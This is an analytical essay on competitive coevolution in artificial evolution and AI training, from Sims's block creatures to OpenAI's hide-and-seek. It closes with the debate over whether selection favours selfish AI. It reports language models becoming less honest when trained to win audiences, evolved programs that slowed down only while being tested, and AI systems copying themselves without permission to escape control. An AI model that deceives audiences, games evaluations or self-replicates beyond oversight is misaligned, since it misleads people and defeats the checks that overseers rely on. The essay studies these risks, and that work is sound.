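Nolfi and Floreano's prey robots repeatedly gained and lost fast movement as the predators switched between chasing and waiting, while the scoring rule stayed the same. This comes close to showing that the trait depended on the predators' evolved behavior, although nobody froze the predators at the right moments to test it directly. Fast movement is hardly what anyone would call unexpected in prey, so a trait can owe a lot to evolved opponents without being surprising.

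### Creatures that fought over a cube

In 1994, Sims also made block creatures compete, in the contest on which Miconi and Channon later modelled theirs. Two creatures started on opposite sides of a cube and had eight simulated seconds to gain control of it. If d₁ and d₂ were their final distances from the cube, the first creature's fitness was

f₁ = 1 + (d₂ − d₁) ÷ (d₁ + d₂)

and the second creature's was 2 − f₁. Suppose a creature ends 1 unit from the cube and its opponent ends 3 units away. The creature scores 1.5. If it got within 0.5 units, it would score 1.71, and if it instead shoved its opponent back to 5 units, it would score 1.67. The formula therefore pays almost as much for keeping the opponent away as for getting closer.

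In most of Sims's runs, two populations evolved against each other, and each creature faced the other population's best member from the previous generation. Some creatures pushed their opponents away. Others moved the cube and followed it, or covered it so that the opponent could not reach it. Several used one arm to bat the cube sideways and the other to catch it, and one of these was the overall winner when Sims played the best creatures from many runs against each other. Blair and Pollack, in *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?*, describe competing populations that overtook each other as each found answers to the other's behaviour. In one run, however, a population succeeded early and the other never found an effective reply.

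Pushing the opponent away does not count, because the formula rewards it against any opponent. Covering the cube does not count either, because when both creatures touched the cube, Sims gave extra credit to the one that surrounded it more. Counter-strategies that exploited a specific weakness in an opponent are better candidates. Some stopped working within a few generations, after the opponents had changed slightly, as one would expect if they worked only against particular opponents. But Sims judged the results by eye and did not compare them with runs against frozen opponents, so these counter-strategies remain untested.

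Some creatures in Sims's contest reached the cube by falling forward onto it, even though he tried to prevent this by letting each body settle under gravity before the start and making taller creatures start further back. Falling had also raised scores under the fixed measure for walking, so it can't be attributed to the contest. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims also mentions outtakes with "unexpected methods of cheating" from a project that included both solitary tasks and contests.

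### Players that let each other survive

Competing players can also evolve to compete less than the designer wanted. Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair came to this problem through backgammon. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon had become one of the world's best backgammon players after learning largely by playing itself, while self-play had produced disappointing results in many other games. In *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (1998), they suspected that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to backgammon itself.

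Pollack and Blair replaced Tesauro's learning method with a much simpler one. The initial champion was a neural network with 3,980 connection weights, all set to zero. In each generation, the champion played a few games against a slightly mutated copy of itself. If the copy won enough of them, the champion's weights moved 5% of the way towards the copy's. After 100,000 generations, the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on human experts' preferences. Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on “Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy”*, replied that this was well below the standard of the 1992 networks, which Pollack and Blair believed they had roughly matched. The simple method still learned far more than one might expect from random changes and a few games.

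Pollack and Blair's explanation is that backgammon prevents what they call collusion. The players do not agree to anything. Collusion here means a pattern of play that keeps both sides in place without making either of them better. It can take several forms:

- The players draw every game.
- They take turns giving each other easy wins.
- They keep playing the same narrow style of game, so nothing exposes their weaknesses elsewhere.

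The rule for replacing the champion can allow draws and alternate wins to persist. If a challenger has to win more than half of ten games, the champion stays in place after ten draws or after five easy wins for each side.

A narrow style of play can maintain itself without a rule that favors it. If most games lead into one kind of position, skill in those positions helps players win. Players with that skill then do better by steering games towards those positions, which makes the skill even more useful. Skill in other positions brings no advantage, so the population can lose it, just as prey that no longer meet ambushers lose their ability to dodge.

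Pollack and Blair cite Peter Angeline's 1994 work on the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma when discussing the habit of taking turns to win. In this game, two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. With the usual payoffs, a player who betrays a cooperator gets 5 points and the cooperator gets none, while two betrayers get 1 each. Players who take turns betraying each other average 2.5 points per round, much better than constant mutual betrayal, though two constant cooperators would get 3 each.

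Pollack and Blair call the results "mediocre stable states", by analogy with evolutionarily stable strategies. Cartlidge and Bullock later used the term for populations that fitness sharing keeps divided into specialists. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination* (2025) reports that Ficici and Pollack described a stable equilibrium in 1998 in which both sides stop innovating. It also reports that Moran and Pollack found in 2019 that mixing cooperation with competition can make evolved complexity grow more.

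Backgammon makes all three forms of collusion difficult. It has no draws, and the dice push players out of any narrow style and make it hard to lose on purpose. Pollack and Blair took 100 positions from each stage of play and replayed each one with 200 different dice sequences. While the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, a player's chance of winning typically stayed between about 15% and 85%, so a deliberate early blunder does not guarantee the opponent a win.

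Blair and Pollack offer a similar explanation for Sims's contest. A creature that can handle only cubes on the left of the arena can improve by handling cubes slightly further to the right, and no natural barrier stops it from continuing to improve this way. They present this as a hypothesis and did not, for example, build a version of backgammon that allowed collusion and check whether learning failed.

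A narrow style is a good candidate for endogenous selection because it succeeds against opponents who share it, though an outside expert could exploit it. But the evidence from backgammon is about why a narrow style did not evolve there, and we would need a controlled experiment to show one evolving. Playing for draws is a weaker candidate, since a rule that keeps the champion after a draw rewards draws against any challenger.

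To study learning rather than collusion, Pollack and Blair evolved new backgammon networks against a fixed opponent, the champion from generation 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 of their original run. Against the weakest champion, the networks improved quickly and then slowed down. Against the strongest, they improved slowly at first and sped up once they began winning more often. On average over four runs, all of them did worse than networks that evolved by the same procedure against their own current champion.

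Backgammon skill therefore fails the test for endogenous selection, because it still evolved when the opponents were frozen. Evolving opponents helped the networks learn by keeping games close to even, but the skills they learned also helped against fixed opponents. Pagie and Mitchell's particle rules also fail the test, because they scored well on ordinary strings too.

### A move that crashed the opponents

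In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's artificial intelligence class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs for a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. Most entries searched ahead for good moves, but one used an evolved neural network that could choose squares enormously far from the centre. Lehman and colleagues report that the network evolved to win by playing one of these distant squares immediately. The other programs enlarged their stored boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed, which forfeited the game.

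The rule rewarded only wins, and this move won because of how the opponents stored the board. It would probably have been a wasted turn against a program that recorded only the occupied squares. The move's success therefore depended on the opponents, but they were other students' entries, and Lehman and colleagues do not describe them as evolving. People had written the code that the move exploited, just as they had written the test that accepted an empty list.

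This striking case fails as evidence of endogenous selection. It would have been much better evidence if the opponents' way of storing the board had itself evolved and the distant move had spread only afterward.

### Hide-and-seek

*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, describes a longer sequence of unrequested behaviour. The researchers trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. At each time step, every hider gained 1 point if all the hiders were out of sight and lost 1 if a seeker saw any of them. The seekers received the opposite. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers could not move and nobody scored, which gave the hiders time to prepare. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, but they earned no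 points directly for doing so.

The agents went through six strategies:

| Strategy | Side | Approximate games played | Why it paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | Both | From early on | Points depended on whether seekers could see hiders |
| Building shelters from boxes | Hiders | 25 million | Walls blocked the seekers' view |
| Climbing over walls with ramps | Seekers | 100 million | Hiders were inside shelters |
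| Locking ramps far from the shelter | Hiders | 110 million | Seekers had started using ramps |
| "Surfing" on boxes | Seekers | 380 million | Ramps were no longer near the shelter |
| Locking the boxes too | Hiders | Later still | Seekers had started surfing |

Surfing was possible because the simulator let agents push themselves in any direction even when they were not standing on the ground. If an agent stood on a box and grabbed it, the box moved too. Seekers took a box to a locked ramp, used the ramp to climb onto the box, and rode it to the shelter. Baker and colleagues had expected ramp defence to be the final stage. OpenAI said it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies, and Quanta Magazine reported that the researchers had not foreseen surfing.

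Agents found other faults. Packt, a technology publisher, lists hiders that exploited the contact physics to push ramps out of the play area, and seekers that launched themselves upwards by running a ramp into a wall at the right angle. Without a penalty for leaving the play area, hiders sometimes took a box and kept running, so Baker and colleagues subtracted 10 points from agents that went too far outside it.

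These agents, like AlphaStar's, learned by reinforcement learning, so better agents did not leave more copies. Their opponents still determined which behaviour earned points, and the same test can be applied to behaviour that spreads through learning.

Running away with a box is a poor candidate for a strategy that is rewarded only against certain opponents, because it would help against almost any seeker. Locking the ramps is a much better candidate. It takes time that the hiders could spend on their shelter, and it helps only if seekers climb ramps. Using ramps, in turn, helps mainly when hiders have built walls to climb over. Baker and colleagues saw shelter building, ramp use and ramp locking appear in that order in three independent runs, as one would expect if each strategy created the reward for the next.

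The designers' physics made surfing possible, and the hiders' earlier learning made it worthwhile, because seekers with a usable ramp beside the shelter would have had little reason to surf. A designer could remove surfing by fixing the physics, or possibly by stopping the hiders' training before they learned to build shelters. So a trait that exploits a simulator fault may also depend on evolved opponents.

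For their main comparison, Baker and colleagues trained agents without rivals, rather than against frozen opponents, and rewarded them for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents moved boxes a great deal when only new box positions counted as unfamiliar, but much less when everything an agent could observe counted. The comparison shows that hide-and-seek directed agents towards objects without the designers having to single them out. But it changed the reward and removed the opponents at the same time, so it cannot separate their effects.

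We still lack evidence that seekers learn to use ramps because hiders build shelters. Stopping the hiders' training before they learn to build shelters would test this explanation. If the seekers still learned to use ramps to reach them, the explanation would be wrong. When Baker and colleagues varied the starting layouts less, fewer stages appeared, and hiders sometimes learned to carry boxes around as shields.

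### Language models that compete for an audience

Competition can also reward behaviour that designers forbid. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained language models to write messages that would beat rival messages, and found that many of the models became less honest, even though their prompts included instructions to stay truthful.

El and Zou used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and three tasks: sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news articles. The training procedure was as follows:

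1. The model read a product description, biography or article and wrote two messages about it.
2. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played 20 audience members with different biographies, who each explained their thoughts and chose one message.
3. The model trained on the message that most of the audience preferred, and on the reasoning it had written before that message.

In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the audience's thoughts. El and Zou compared trained and untrained models on 1,024 new items for each task, using GPT-4o to check the messages for misrepresentation, disinformation and other problems. The table gives the results for text feedback.

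| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Share of messages with misrepresentation or disinformation, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9%, then 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3%, then 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7%, then 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1%, then 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7%, then 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8%, then 5.5% |

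In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. In another, it changed a reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also rose, from 26.7% to 29.9% of messages for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama.

Some of these changes are small in absolute terms despite their large headline percentages. With the simpler training method, misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57%, or about five more pitches out of 1,024. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deception, but the gain came from Llama trained with the simpler method and the rise from Llama trained with text feedback. Its election figures combine a gain for Llama with harms for Qwen. Its three social media figures all come from Qwen trained with text feedback.

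The link between winning and dishonesty is also inconsistent. Qwen's sales pitches became less honest but hardly won more often, and Llama's social media posts won more often but contained less disinformation. El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by demographics such as age and income instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales and populism in elections again rose on average, but election disinformation did not change on average. They averaged three runs of the GPT-4o judge in each case, which reduces noise in the judging but does not show how much the results would vary if they retrained the models.

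People shown sales pitches from Llama before and after training preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This suggests that the gain in persuasiveness was not limited to the simulated audience. The comparison does not show that false claims caused the gain, because the trained pitches could also have differed in style.

The study fails the test for endogenous selection. The audience never changed, and both competing messages came from the same model. El and Zou describe a single pass of training on the winning messages, so the model had little chance to adapt to rivals that were also becoming more deceptive. If the audience consistently ranks messages by appeal, the contest works like the number game, in which the higher number wins regardless of what else is in the population. A fixed score for appeal could then favour the same false claims.

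El and Zou describe their results as a possible "race to the bottom". Rivals would drive such a race only if their dishonesty made it more advantageous for a model to be dishonest too. A direct test would compare how much a false claim helps against honest rivals with how much it helps against dishonest ones. A second test would have the audience rate each message alone and train the model on the highest-rated messages. If dishonesty rose as much as it did with competition, the rivals would not be the cause.

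Letting the audience learn would make the experiment more like host-parasite coevolution. Buyers could come to distrust claims that had misled them, and sellers would then need either more honest pitches or new kinds of false claim. El and Zou suggest that real people might penalise fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge, which the simulated audience did not do.

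## Is selection by coevolving opponents natural selection?

An experiment with frozen opponents can show whether rivals selected a particular trait, but not whether the whole process should be called natural selection. In natural selection, some organisms leave more offspring than others without anyone choosing them, while in artificial selection a breeder decides which ones reproduce. Competitive coevolution resembles artificial selection because a programmer writes the rule for reproduction, but it also resembles natural selection because a trait's effect on fitness depends on rivals that are also evolving.

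### Grades of control

In 1989, Norman Packard distinguished extrinsic adaptation, in which a specified fitness function governs evolution, from intrinsic adaptation, which happens by itself when many interacting parts of a system evolve together. Channon and Damper (2000) quote Packard's distinction in *Towards the evolutionary emergence of increasingly complex advantageous behaviours*, and call extrinsic adaptation artificial selection and intrinsic adaptation natural selection.

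The biologist Thomas Ray complains in *Genetic Algorithms* (1996) that researchers talk freely of natural selection although their algorithms do not use it. The programmer decides what form a solution can take, writes the fitness function and designs the mutations. The software then copies the winners, which cannot copy themselves. Ray calls this total control, and in *Digital Evolution* (1996) he discusses deliberate attempts to give it up.

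Ray also classified existing systems in a table with a column for natural selection, and he explains the column's entries in *Natural Selection* (1996). Most systems have a blank in that column because their fitness function comes from outside and never changes. A program in which users bred images to their own taste has an A, for aesthetic. The few systems in which programs last only by surviving and reproducing have an X. Sims's contest over the cube has a P, for partial natural selection. Its criterion, possession of the cube, stays the same, but whether a creature can meet it depends on its opponent.

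By that reasoning, the number game would also get a P, even though its designer can predict what selection will favour. Ray's P therefore does not distinguish such contests from those in which the winning traits change with the rivals.

### Farmers and nomads

Channon and Damper go further, arguing that artificial selection can select only for what someone has specified. If a kind of behaviour that nobody specified evolves, it must have been selected through interactions within the system, and that is natural selection. On their view, any artificial selection is then just part of the environment.

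Their example is an experiment that Sannier and Goodman published in 1987. Simple programs moved around a grid with two farms that grew food in opposite seasons. A farm yielded less if the programs had overgrazed or neglected it in the previous period. Eating raised a program's strength, while time and reproduction lowered it. Programs reproduced above one level of strength and died below another.

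Two ways of life evolved. Farmers stayed at one farm, and their numbers rose and fell with its seasons. Nomads circled the grid and passed through each farm in its summer. When the researchers tested the groups separately, the farmers survived without nomads, but the nomads died out without farmers because no one kept the farms productive between visits. This shows that being a nomad was an advantage only once farmers existed, although the rule for gaining strength was the same for everybody. Nobody ran this kind of test on Sims's creatures.

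The general argument is weaker than the example, because part of it is true by definition. Channon and Damper admit that artificial selection can surprise an experimenter, for instance when a solution uses only a fraction of its genome or exploits a property of its simulated body that nobody had noticed. They do not count such cases as emergence, because they attribute the surprise to the observer's ignorance. This rules out every surprise that a fixed score can produce, so it is almost guaranteed that they will find the remaining ones come from natural selection.

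There is still a factual difference, however, because under a fixed score, changes in the population cannot make a worthless behaviour valuable. Sims's walkers scored well by falling over from the first time one of them did it, whereas a nomad born before there were any farmers would have starved.

Leaving out some of the specification also has a practical advantage. Channon and Damper cite Zaera, Cliff and Bruten, who failed to evolve artificial fish that swam in schools and reported that writing a fitness function for schooling could be at least as hard as designing the behaviour by hand. Craig Reynolds avoided a similar problem by evolving agents that played tag against each other, so he did not have to design a pursuer first. But few people who used coevolution meant it as a step towards natural selection. Hillis wanted shorter sorting networks, and found it ironic that improving the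 search kept making it more like biology.

### A game that its players cannot change

Tim Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* points out that in all these contests, coevolving agents compete in a game that someone else defined, and they have no way to develop a new one. Hillis's parasites, for example, could evolve only into other lists to sort, some of them harder.

Taylor contrasts such systems with ones in which programs compete for resources they need to copy themselves, such as memory or processor time. The best-known is Ray's Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory starts with a single hand-written program that copies itself. Programs take turns running a certain number of instructions, and random errors alter their code. Altered programs that can still copy themselves leave descendants. Tierra has no task or score. When the memory fills up, a routine called the reaper deletes mainly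 the oldest programs, but it deletes those that cause errors sooner.

Parasites soon evolved in Tierra. They had lost almost half their code, including the instructions for copying, and ran a neighbour's instead, which let them reproduce almost twice as fast. They could not replace the hosts they depended on, and the numbers of both rose and fell in cycles. Some hosts then evolved a defence that made parasites copy the host's code instead of their own. Living off a neighbour's code was something like a new game, which Hillis's system did not allow for.

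But Ray's design had made this game easy to find, since two small changes were enough to produce Tierra's most famous results. Programs in Tierra locate their own parts by four-digit labels. Channon and Damper recount Ray's report that changing one digit in the label of the copying routine can produce a parasite. The label then matches the one that marks the end of the program, so the altered program measures itself as shorter and copies only its first part. When it looks for a copying routine, it finds the one in a neighboring program. Channon and Damper add that another one-digit change produces a host that measures itself again after every copy. A parasite that borrows this host's routine gets one copy of itself and from then on copies the host.

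Taylor therefore denies that even Tierra is creative in the full sense. He calls a system creative only if its members can sense new aspects of their surroundings, begin to use something like sound or light, or change what counts as an individual, as single cells did when they formed bodies. Hillis's system doesn't meet this standard either, but the two systems differ in how much their rules leave open. Core War lies somewhere between them, because its warriors can rewrite any part of the memory, including their own code, but must still win battles that someone else schedules.

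### Who sets each part

Selection in each of these systems has several parts, and a different person or process can control each part. In all seven systems below, someone outside the system decides when to stop, so the table leaves that part out.

| System | Game and payoff | Who meets whom | Who reproduces | Source of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-score algorithm | Designer | No opponents | Designer's selection rule | Random changes of a kind the designer chose |
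| Fitness sharing | Designer, but crowding divides the reward | No opponents | Designer's selection rule | Random changes |
| Hillis's networks and parasites | Designer | Designer pairs them by grid site, and evolution fills the sites | Best-scoring half, with mates nearby | Random changes |
| Sims's creatures | Designer | Designer picks the other population's latest champion, and evolution supplies it | Designer's selection rule | Random changes |
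| AlphaStar's league | Designer | Designer's formula, applied to the agents' win rates | No agent has offspring, and the league saves copies as opponents | Learning that starts from human games |
| Digital Red Queen | Designer | Designer includes earlier champions, and evolution supplies them | A randomly chosen warrior, whose new version stays if it outscores its cell's occupant | A language model with fixed instructions |
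| Tierra | No task or score | Neighbours in memory | Programs copy themselves, and the reaper deletes mainly the oldest | Random errors at rates Ray set |

Opponents are the first part of selection that the population supplies instead of the designer. This happens in Hillis's system, Sims's contest, AlphaStar's league and Digital Red Queen, and it is all Ray meant by partial natural selection. The designer's software still controls reproduction in every evolutionary system except Tierra, and even in Tierra Ray controlled death through the reaper.

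The designer's rules also differ in where they apply selection. In Hillis's system, scores determine which individuals reproduce. In Digital Red Queen, as Kumar and colleagues describe it, the algorithm picks parents at random from the warriors it has kept, so a good score only gets a warrior into that group. Both rules let high scorers leave more descendants, but Digital Red Queen does so less directly.

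Mutations in Hillis's system are random, changing about one site in a thousand in each generation. The language model in Digital Red Queen does something closer to design, because it was trained on human writing and is instructed to improve the warrior. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026) argues that AI used in this way is a source of structured variation, not a substitute for selection within a population. That description fits Digital Red Queen, because the model never receives the results of battles.

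A system can also move from one row to another during a run. PolyWorld, a simulated world that Larry Yaeger described in 1993, starts with random creatures and uses an improvised fitness function to choose which ones to breed. Once the creatures mate often enough to maintain their numbers, the function is no longer needed. In some runs the first creatures managed this at once, and in others no population ever did.

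*Evolutionary Systems Thinking* also offers a way to grade such systems by how much of the process arises from within. In the weakest grade, behaviour follows from feedback that the modeller specified. In the middle grade, the population also determines how common each type becomes. In the strongest grade, what has already evolved changes the conditions that later arrivals must meet. Fitness sharing among known types reaches the middle grade. Hillis's system partly reaches the strongest, since each new parasite changes what a network has to survive, but the ways in which parasites can affect networks never change.

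### Is a rule for scoring a specification?

A sceptic could reply that coevolution is artificial selection with a more complicated fitness function. Hillis's function takes two inputs, the network and the parasites at its site, where an ordinary function takes one. But on this view it is as much a specification as any other, because Hillis wrote it before the run and it stayed the same throughout.

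The sceptic is right about some games. In the number game, the formula could simply reward bigger numbers, and selection would go in the same direction, though at a different speed. The opponents are only an awkward way to measure size. Where opponents can reverse the order of two candidates, the formula specifies much less. It rewards beating the current opponents, who are themselves a product of earlier selection, so two runs with the same formula can favour opposite traits.

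The objection also applies to Tierra, which the sceptic probably doesn't want. Ray wrote the rules by which Tierra's simulated computer determines which program gets copied, given the contents of the memory. If selection is artificial whenever a written rule leads from a population to its offspring, then selection in Tierra is artificial, and selection in nature is natural only because no one wrote the laws of physics. "Artificial" can be used consistently in this way, but it then describes who wrote the rules and hardly helps anyone predict which traits will spread.

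Another objection is that the designer's inability to foresee the path of evolution cannot be what makes coevolution natural, because the designer of a fixed-score search doesn't foresee it either. If they did, there would be no point in searching. Hillis, for example, did not know which 65-exchange network his first version would find.

This is correct, and it counts against Channon and Damper's emphasis on novelty. But a designer who doesn't know which candidate will win may still know the standard by which it will win. With a fixed score, Hillis could have tested any two networks on all 65,536 inputs before the run and said which one selection would favour in generation 3,000. With parasites, the answer depends on the tests that have evolved by then, and the only general way to find those tests is to carry out the run, so he would know neither the winner nor the standard in advance.

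### The power to stop, veto or retest

Designers can also intervene by ending a run, deleting a champion or testing it against opponents they picked themselves. One might conclude that the selection is theirs, because whatever survives does so with their permission.

The power to intervene does not by itself make selection artificial; it matters whether and how someone uses it. Ray could have switched Tierra off or deleted its parasites, just as a farmer could shoot every fox on the farm. If such unused powers made selection artificial, little selection near people would count as natural. Retesting the champions only after a run affects which program gets published, but not which programs reproduced. But if the programmer removes programs from the population when they fail a retest, the retest becomes part of the fitness function and the designer's share of selection grows.

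A veto can block only the faults that the test behind it detects. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding under human control can go wrong, because people judge increasingly complex AI systems by their behaviour, and rare disasters may never show up in the behaviour they observe, just as random tests seldom exposed the errors in Hillis's nearly correct networks.

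Selection can also favor traits that evade the veto. When Ofria deleted mutants that copied themselves too fast, the survivors were programs that slowed down only while he was testing them. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* warns that imperfect control over reproduction selects most strongly for traits that escape it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. But Ofria's programs copied themselves, so those that copied faster outside the test directly produced more descendants. Hillis's sorting networks could not gain this way, because his software did all the copying.

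### Breeding useful programs

The classification matters most for predicting what evolved systems will be good at. *Digital Husbandry* (Ray, 1995) predicted that digital organisms evolving freely would do no useful work, because natural selection favors only what perpetuates their own genes. To get programs that steer robots or interpret language, people would have to breed them, as they bred dogs, cattle and rice.

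In Tierra, programs became much more efficient, but only at copying themselves. The shortest that could still do so without a host were just over a quarter the length of Ray's original. Competitive coevolution produces useful results because the designer sets the game that the evolving rivals play. A backgammon network must play backgammon to beat other networks, even if its strategy works only against them.

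Core War shows the difference clearly because some of its warriors also copy themselves. In Digital Red Queen, those copies help a warrior survive a battle, but they are not its offspring, whereas in Tierra they would be. A warrior in Digital Red Queen could fill the memory with a thousand copies and still leave no descendants if another warrior in its cell scored higher.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

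Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, applied Darwinian reasoning to the AI industry as a whole. He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because AI systems vary, developers copy the successful ones, and companies and armed forces compete too hard to choose carefully. He also argued that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and concluded that the most influential AI agents will probably pursue their own interests with little regard for people.

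Hendrycks imagines companies that give their agents different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The agent with the looser limit has more options and will generally do better, so other companies copy it. A few developers who build well-behaved agents cannot prevent this, because their agents lose customers. The change could be fast, because software can pass through many generations in the time a person takes to grow up.

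In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. Hendrycks relies on a minimal definition by the biologist Richard Lewontin, which requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more offspring than others, and that the differences are heritable. Dog breeding meets all three conditions, but breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or keeping them from breeding. The tendency towards selfishness comes from blind selection, which is a narrower category, so meeting Lewontin's conditions is not enough to show that selection will tend to produce selfishness.

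Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI development to domestication. They judge domestication by who controls reproduction, a criterion they take from biology. People decide which AI systems to develop, release and discard, so the systems count as domesticated. House cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AI systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without supervision. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that competition among such systems could be very dangerous.

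They also warn that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with them and predicts a more ordinary fault. Because people select AI for being useful and pleasing, it should tend to flatter users, which can reinforce their unrealistic beliefs.

### Where competitive training falls

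By the criterion of who controls reproduction, every competitive system in this account except Tierra is fully domesticated. Its programs leave copies only if the designer's software makes them. But control over copying is separate from control over what pays, and the two can come in any combination:

| | Designer fixes what pays | What pays depends on rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Software copies the winners | Fixed-score algorithm | Hillis, Sims, Digital Red Queen |
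| Programs copy themselves | Avida without parasites, where set tasks earn the resource for copying | Tierra |

Breeding fighting dogs from the winners of fights has the same structure as Hillis's system. The breeder decides which dogs mate, but the other breeders' dogs determine whether speed or strength wins. A breeder who prefers gentler dogs can breed them, but those dogs will lose fights.

Competitive training therefore partly supports both sides. It supports Boudry and Friederich on selfishness, because an agent in such a system can affect its own copying only through its score. Selection therefore favours a drive to survive or multiply for its own sake only if that drive helps the agent win. Competitive training also supports Hendrycks on the more limited point that people can have complete control over reproduction and still not choose which traits spread. For example, OpenAI's researchers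 controlled every part of hide-and-seek, yet seekers learned to surf on boxes.

Boudry and Friederich accept that competition between companies can lead to outcomes that none of them intended. They do not regard this as blind selection, because consumers and companies still make each choice with some purpose in mind. That is a reasonable way to define blind selection, but it is less reassuring about what will happen, because a company that has to match its rivals may end up selecting for something it would rather avoid.

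### Evolvable AI

The argument resumed in 2026, when Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in *Evolvable AI* of AI systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can all evolve. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments and people gradually lose control. They argue that even very simple replicators reliably evolve cheating, parasitism and deception in ecosystems. Competitive training does not fit neatly into either scenario, because people control reproduction but set only some of the fitness criteria.

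Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, agrees with the distinction but thinks AI is still far from an ecosystem. The test case is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model write new versions of them, and tests these on programming problems. Müller and colleagues see it as moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Boudry answers that people wrote the problems, and that success on them largely decides which agents have offspring. On the evidence he gives, the system belongs with fixed-score algorithms. If its agents had to beat one another instead, their fitness would begin to depend on the population, but by Boudry's criterion the system would be just as domesticated.

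They also disagree about whether breeding is a good model. Müller and colleagues object that farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour, which made them no harder to control. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could help it escape control. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board, while many current AI agents can run code and use other computers.

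Boudry has the better historical argument on whether people must understand what they breed. In *What Does AI Want?* he notes that breeders worked for thousands of years without any knowledge of genetics, judging animals purely by how they looked and behaved. But breeders did not have to worry about a dog that behaved well only while someone was evaluating it.

Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, and Müller and colleagues think that so many users with different aims look more like an ecology than a farm. Boudry points out that many farmers with different tastes also produced the old dog breeds and crop varieties. Different tastes should make it less likely that every lineage turns selfish in the same way, but they also make it harder for anyone to veto a model, since one that a developer discards can survive with another.

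Copying without permission would end the domestication. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they did so by exploiting security flaws in the target computers. Such copying removes one of the barriers between breeding and an ecosystem. Natural selection would also require the copies to differ in heritable ways that affect how many further copies they leave. Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as marginal cases because they spread without mutating.

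*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers what happens when AI systems design their successors. The traits of later systems will then depend partly on how well earlier ones designed and spread their descendants. At first, people will still decide which lineages grow, because they allocate the computing power.

Even natural selection in the full sense need not favour pure selfishness. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of people and AI systems that depend on each other. Behaviour that benefits people reduces an AI lineage's immediate reproduction, but it can strengthen people's capacity to support AI. Selection can then favour a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour, because lineages with the mixture grow faster in the long run than lineages with only one. If the help is too poorly targeted, selection favours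 no helpful behaviour. These results come from a model and depend on AI systems continuing to need people.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but think regulators cannot apply it until someone turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the system around a model can evolve, as well as what the model can do. A threshold based only on who controls copying would treat breeding by benchmark score and breeding from contest winners the same, although the population determines far more of what spreads when selection is by contest.
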